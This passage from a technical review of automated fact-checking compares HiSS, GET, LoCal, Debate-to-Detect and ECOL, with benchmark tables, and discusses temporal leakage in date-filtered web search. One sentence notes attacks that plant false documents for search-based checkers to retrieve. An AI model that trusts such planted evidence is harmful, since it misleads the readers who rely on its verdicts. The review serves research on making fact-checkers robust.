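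GPT-3.5 generates the same question about food and agriculture, but this time it is not confident in its answer. The program sends the question to Google, discards results whose web addresses contain terms such as "fact check", and pastes the top remaining snippet into the prompt. According to the snippet, the Department of Agriculture's food programs account for about 5% of federal spending. GPT-3.5 generates no more questions, so it chooses "false", one of the dataset's six labels.

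Simpler prompts did worse on this claim. GPT-3.5 answered "true" when asked directly. With chain of thought, it invented a Congressional Budget Office report confirming both percentages. ReAct, a method that alternates between reasoning and searching, reached the right label for a bad reason. Its search returned federal spending as a share of the whole economy, which doesn't show how the government divides the money, but GPT-3.5 concluded that this contradicted the claim.

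### What the splitting contributes

Zhang and Gao tested HiSS on 200 claims from RAWFC and 1,251 from LIAR. RAWFC is the Snopes dataset also used for L-Defense, and LIAR is a set of political statements that PolitiFact rated on a six-point scale. CofCED, the strongest earlier system, was trained on each dataset, while the other methods used GPT-3.5 with four examples.

| Method | Searches the web? | F1, RAWFC | F1, LIAR |
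|---|---|---|---|
| CofCED | Yes | 52.0 | 29.5 |
| Direct question | No | 48.5 | 27.0 |
| Chain of thought | No | 44.4 | 23.7 |
| Chain of thought with a search for the claim | Yes | 49.2 | 25.4 |
| ReAct | Yes | 49.8 | 31.0 |
| HiSS | Yes | 53.9 | 37.5 |

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since L-Defense scored about six points higher on RAWFC a year later. HiSS's lead on RAWFC was also small, with about 109 correct verdicts to CofCED's 102 and ReAct's 97. These counts are estimated from average recall, which is close to accuracy because the three labels are almost equally common in the test set.

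The larger lead on LIAR comes mostly from precision. HiSS's average recall was 31.3%, barely above CofCED's 29.6%, but its average precision was 46.8%, compared with CofCED's 29.5%. If a model rarely uses a label but is usually right when it does, that label can raise average precision a lot without adding many correct verdicts.

Zhang and Gao also tested HiSS on RAWFC with parts removed. Removing the splitting lowered the score by 1.5 points, or about three claims. Removing the questions, so that GPT-3.5 searched for each subclaim directly, lowered it by 2.9 points. Without any searching, the score was 49.8, four to five points below the full method. The evidence mattered more than the splitting, though a single sentence has few parts to split.

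The confidence check saved many searches because GPT-3.5 reported being confident about 690 of the 934 questions it generated about the 200 claims. Searching for every answer raised the score by only about a point. But these were old claims, and many of their subjects had probably appeared in GPT-3.5's training data. With new events, a model can report confidence in a fact that has since changed, such as who holds an office, and skip the search.

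HiSS's explanations were easier to follow than CofCED's. Three judges gave HiSS's an overall rating of 2.54 out of 3, compared with 2.69 for journalists' explanations and 1.74 for CofCED's, although agreement among the judges was fairly low. In a review of 40 incorrect verdicts, HiSS's reasoning contained invented facts in only 5% of cases and omitted a necessary point in 13%. At least four-fifths of these errors must therefore have had another cause, such as weak evidence or disagreement over how false a half-truth is.

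Real articles are also much longer than these claims. At HiSS's rate of almost five questions per claim, checking an article with 20 claims would take more than 90 questions. A person or a system must also first decide which sentences are worth checking.

### Linking words across the evidence

Before researchers used large language models for this, they trained small networks to find the relevant details in retrieved documents. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced one called GET in *Evidence-aware Fake News Detection with Graph Neural Networks* to handle relevant evidence whose two halves may be far apart in a document. In their example, one passage names the Trump administration, and another, many words later, mentions "opening up a prison of 5,000 Taliban".

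GET turns the claim and each document into a network of words. It connects words that appear close together, and it merges repeated words into a single node. Both passages in the example contain "Taliban", so they become neighbours in the network although they are far apart on the page. Each word then updates its list of numbers using its neighbours:

new(i) = z × update(i) + (1 − z) × old(i)

Here update(i) combines information from the connected words with the word's own numbers, and z is a learned gate that controls how much of the old description to replace.

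Next, GET scores every word in the evidence for redundancy and drops the most redundant 40%. In the example, a passage about inviting people to Camp David adds nothing to the check. Attention alone would give such words a low weight, but they would still add noise. After a last round of updates, GET uses attention to weigh the remaining words against the claim, and then to weigh up to 30 documents against one another. FinerFact's kernels also compare individual words, but between groups of readers' posts rather than between a claim and web pages.

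Xu and colleagues tested GET on 4,341 claims from Snopes and 3,568 from PolitiFact. (These are short statements, not the PolitiFact articles in FakeNewsNet.) The figures are macro-F1 scores:

| Detector | Evidence | Snopes | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 62.1 | 59.7 |
| DeClarE | Web pages | 72.5 | 65.3 |
| CICD | Web pages | 78.9 | 68.2 |
| GET | Web pages | 80.0 | 69.1 |

GET led CICD, the best earlier system, by only about a point. Adding GET's word network to the older DeClarE had a larger effect, raising its scores to 76.1 on Snopes and 68.1 on PolitiFact. The widest gap was between the detectors that used evidence and BERT, which used only the claim. A claim of a few words gives BERT little information, so this gap would probably be smaller for whole articles. The evidence came from searches that used the claim as the query, and Xu and colleagues don't describe any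 limit on the evidence's date.

### Checking how the parts fit together

A claim can lose its meaning when it is split into parts. For example, a checker could split the invented claim "Crime rose because the city cut its police budget", confirm that crime rose and that the city cut the budget, and then accept the claim without checking whether the cut caused the rise.

*LoCal* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a group of language-model agents to catch such mistakes. One agent breaks the claim into smaller tasks, which are either statements to verify or questions to answer. Other agents retrieve evidence and complete the tasks. The program combines the tasks and their answers into a solution, which two evaluators then examine.

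One evaluator checks whether the solution is logically equivalent to the original claim. In the crime example, it should detect that the agents never checked the cause. The other tests the solution against the opposite label. If the agents concluded "true", it checks whether their reasoning would still hold if the claim were false. The two facts about crime and budgets would still be accurate if something else had caused the rise, so they can't justify the verdict. Each evaluator reports its confidence, and the agents revise their work until that confidence is high enough.

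LoCal beat every system it was compared with on two datasets of complex claims, with and without supplied evidence. But *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (2024), a survey, warns that coordinating several agents adds work and makes a system more sensitive to planning errors. If the first agent never creates a task for the disputed part of the claim, the later agents have to detect the omission.

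Lisena's *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* describes a program that explicitly identifies whether one event causes, prevents, enables or is intended to bring about another, in both the claim and the evidence. It then applies rules to find contradictions, circular causes and cherry-picking. The rules give the same result every time, unlike a language-model evaluator's advice, but they depend on the program having identified the events correctly.

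Checkers that search for evidence can now score high when the answer is on record. Kolli, Rosenbaum and Cavelius (2025) report an F1 of 0.93 on FEVER without training on it. People wrote FEVER's claims from Wikipedia articles, and this score covers only claims that the evidence supports or refutes. Recent systems for harder claims are often tested on similar data. *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* (2026), for example, uses HOVER, whose claims can require four linked pieces of evidence. News is harder to check, and even the best models scored lower on *LiveFact*.

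### Debate without a library

*Debate-to-Detect* also divides the work among agents, but its agents argue instead of search. GPT-4o first identifies the subject of a news item and writes a short professional profile for the debaters, such as that of a public health expert with 15 years of experience. Four agents must argue that the item is real and four that it is fake. They go through opening statements, rebuttals, a free debate and closing statements.

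Six judges then assess the debate. One summarises it, and each of the other five divides seven points between the two sides for one quality: factuality, reliability of sources, reasoning, clarity or ethics. The 35 points can't split evenly, so one side always wins. In a debate about whether strong liquor prevents COVID-19, the "fake" side won 25 to 10. It had cited the World Health Organization on how much alcohol is needed to inactivate the virus, and had countered a misquotation of a doctor by referring to the original interview.

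The agents didn't look up either source. *Debate-to-Detect* works from the text alone, so such references are either recalled from GPT-4o's training or made up, and the judges can't check which. Needing only the text lets it run as soon as an article is published, but it can't discover anything new about an event. Its scoring is also odd for a test of truth. A false story could lose 2–5 on factuality and 3–4 on sources, then win 4–3 on reasoning and 5–2 on both clarity and ethics, and be judged "real" by 19 points to 16.

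The debate still raised accuracy on Weibo21, from 67.1% when GPT-4o answered directly to 77.0% with an ordinary debate between two agents and 82.2% with the full system. The judging stage mattered most. On a set of English articles, using the weaker GPT-3.5 only for judging lowered F1 by 6.9 points, while using the stronger GPT-4.1 raised it by 3.0. Reversing which side spoke first changed only 12 of 200 verdicts.

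### When there is nothing to find

A search soon after publication may return no independent report of the event. Zhang and Gao give the example of someone who claims to have seen a rare weather phenomenon in a small town. Major news sites might never cover it, even if the person is telling the truth.

How much silence counts against a story depends on how likely silence would be if the story were true:

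odds of fake after silence = odds of fake before × P(silence | fake) ÷ P(silence | true)

Suppose an article reports a plane crash and, judging by its text, has a 10% chance of being fake. Ten minutes later, the probability of finding no other reports might be 0.99 if the story is fake and 0.95 if it is true, because other reporters are still making calls. Finding none would raise the chance of a fake only to 10.4%. By the next day, the probability of finding no other reports of a real crash might be only 0.02, so finding none would raise the chance of a fake to about 85%. These numbers are invented, but a checker needs some estimate of how likely a lack of other reports would be if the story were true or fake. For a story about the weather in a small town, a lack of other reports may never be strong evidence that it is fake.

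HiSS can't express this uncertainty, because none of its labels means "unknown". One of the worked examples in its prompt may even encourage GPT-3.5 to treat a lack of evidence as a sign that a claim is false. The example, about a claim that military lawyers had charged Nancy Pelosi with treason, repeats "There is no evidence to support this claim" before giving the lowest rating, "pants-fire". That verdict also rests on an official denial and the website's satire disclaimer, but GPT-3.5 might copy the phrase without requiring similar evidence.

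Adding a label for "not enough information" doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) showed that a model can learn the label without learning what makes evidence insufficient. Qiu and colleagues trained DeBERTa on scientific claims, varying only the evidence paired with the "not enough information" examples. When that evidence was a fixed placeholder, the model scored perfectly on other placeholders, but it didn't apply the label to any of 54 claims whose evidence human reviewers had confirmed was relevant but inconclusive.

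Training with unrelated passages raised the figure to 22%, and training with closely related but insufficient passages raised it to 69%. Most of the mistakes were verdicts of "supported", because the model treated passages on the same subject as confirmation. The same error could happen with breaking news. If an article blames an explosion on sabotage, ten other reports may confirm the explosion without mentioning a cause, and a checker may count all ten as support for the article.

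Researchers often remove the difficult cases from benchmarks. Lu and Setiawan discarded claims labelled "not enough evidence" from their data. The main test of *Debate-to-Detect* leaves out posts that the researchers considered ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as "The stock market is booming again", as well as the longest 5%. On the complete Weibo21 data, the system's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.8%, and the share of fakes it caught fell from 82.6% to 72.2%. A platform can't remove such posts in advance, though it can decline to label them.

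An "unknown" verdict also depends on the evidence available at the time. Kolli and colleagues searched the web for FEVER claims labelled "not enough information" and frequently found valid evidence, which expert annotators confirmed. A checker run when an article is published would therefore need to repeat its search as new reports appear.

### Searching as if it were publication day

Tests on old claims have the reverse problem, because today's web includes pages written after the claims were made. HiSS removes fact-checking pages by their addresses but sets no date limit. The snippet about food programs, for instance, gives their cost as $182.5 billion, which appears to be the total for 2021, although LIAR came out in 2017. The later figure did no harm here, since 1% would have been wrong in either year. But if a claim is about an event, a later page could reveal the outcome.

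One remedy is to limit search results to pages published before the claim. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025), which introduced QuanTemp++, uses this filter and also excludes more than 150 fact-checking domains.

Search-engine date filters often let through later information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for material on 393 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, allowing only pages from before each question opened. A third of the roughly 39,000 pages from Google contained information from after that date. For 71% of the questions, at least one page strongly hinted at the answer, and for 41%, at least one revealed it outright. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. These percentages are approximate because a language model graded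 the pages, and it agreed exactly with human graders 76% of the time.

El Lahib and colleagues found four ways for the future to get in:

- **Updates.** A page about North Korean missiles first appeared in 2017, but its owners kept adding launches until 2023.
- **Related links.** An article from 2016 had a sidebar mentioning a missile launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
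- **Telling silence.** A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran up to 2025 contained no war, which answered the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

They measured the effect on 93 questions for which a page revealed the answer, using the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The language model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.24 with clean pages, no better than with no pages, and 0.11 with pages that strongly hinted at or revealed the answer. The questions were chosen because a page leaked the answer, so the average effect across all questions would be smaller. Forecasting also differs from fact-checking, where the answer may already be on record when someone makes the claim.

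For fact-checking, the best measure of the drop is still the six points Lu and Setiawan found on AVeriTeC, about half of which were strictly due to hindsight. Evidence available on the day also helped the model, which scored 78.2% with it, about seven points more than it scored with no evidence on a largely overlapping set of claims.

The true figure for publication day could be higher or lower than 78.2%. Only 40% of the 5,565 pieces of evidence had a trustworthy date, and Lu and Setiawan left out most of the others, some of which must have existed by that day. But they dated pages by when they first appeared, so a page updated later could still count as early.

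Hidden updates could also help explain why El Lahib and colleagues found no drop on QuanTemp++. For 70% of its claims, the five pieces of evidence most similar to the claim were the same with and without the date restriction. If some of those pages contained later additions, the additions would help equally in both versions of the test. The researchers recommend using saved copies of the web from the time in question, which would prevent this.

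A live checker faces a different danger, because other people can write its evidence. Wei and colleagues describe attacks that plant false documents where a search will find them. Soon after an event, a planted page would compete with few genuine reports.

### Old claims in new articles

A checker can assess an article without a report about the event it covers if the article repeats an old falsehood. Baris and Boukhers (2021), in *ECOL*, argue that this is common in health news, where the same supposed cures return with each new disease. A rumour that neat alcohol cures COVID-19 was followed by hundreds of deaths from alcohol poisoning in Iran. Doctors knew the effects of drinking neat alcohol before the virus appeared.

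Splitting an article into claims is more useful here than you would guess from HiSS's scores. An article is wrong if any of its essential claims is false, but confirming it requires evidence for all of them, so a checker can sometimes refute a story long before anyone could confirm it. In the hoax about bodies on the Clintons' property, nobody outside the investigation could have immediately ruled out a discovery, but a checker that handled images could have traced the recycled photograph that day. Claims about budgets, laws and past statements can also often be checked at once, because the evidence already exists.

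Baris and Boukhers tested a simple version of this idea with their system, ECOL. For each post about COVID-19, ECOL finds up to ten similar fake health stories from a collection published between 2009 and 2018, converts them to vectors with BERT, and measures how close their average is to the post. It also uses reliability ratings for websites the post links to, and descriptions of those sites from a February 2019 copy of Simple English Wikipedia. The stories and descriptions predate the pandemic, so they contain no hindsight about it.

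The old stories didn't help. BERT correctly classified 97.7% of the 2,140 test posts from their text alone and 97.6% with the old stories added. With the website information as well, it reached 98.1%, nine more posts than with text alone, which was not a significant improvement. BERT made only 49 mistakes using text alone, so any method had little room to improve. ECOL also measures whether a post resembles old fakes in general, not whether it repeats a particular refuted claim, so a warning against drinking alcohol as a cure would resemble them too.

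A fairer test would match each new claim to an individual old one, reuse the evidence from the earlier check, and count how many new fakes have such a match. Even an exact match would need care, because a claim can be false for years and then become true. For example, when a celebrity dies after several death hoaxes, the archive will still contain articles explaining that reports of the death are fake.
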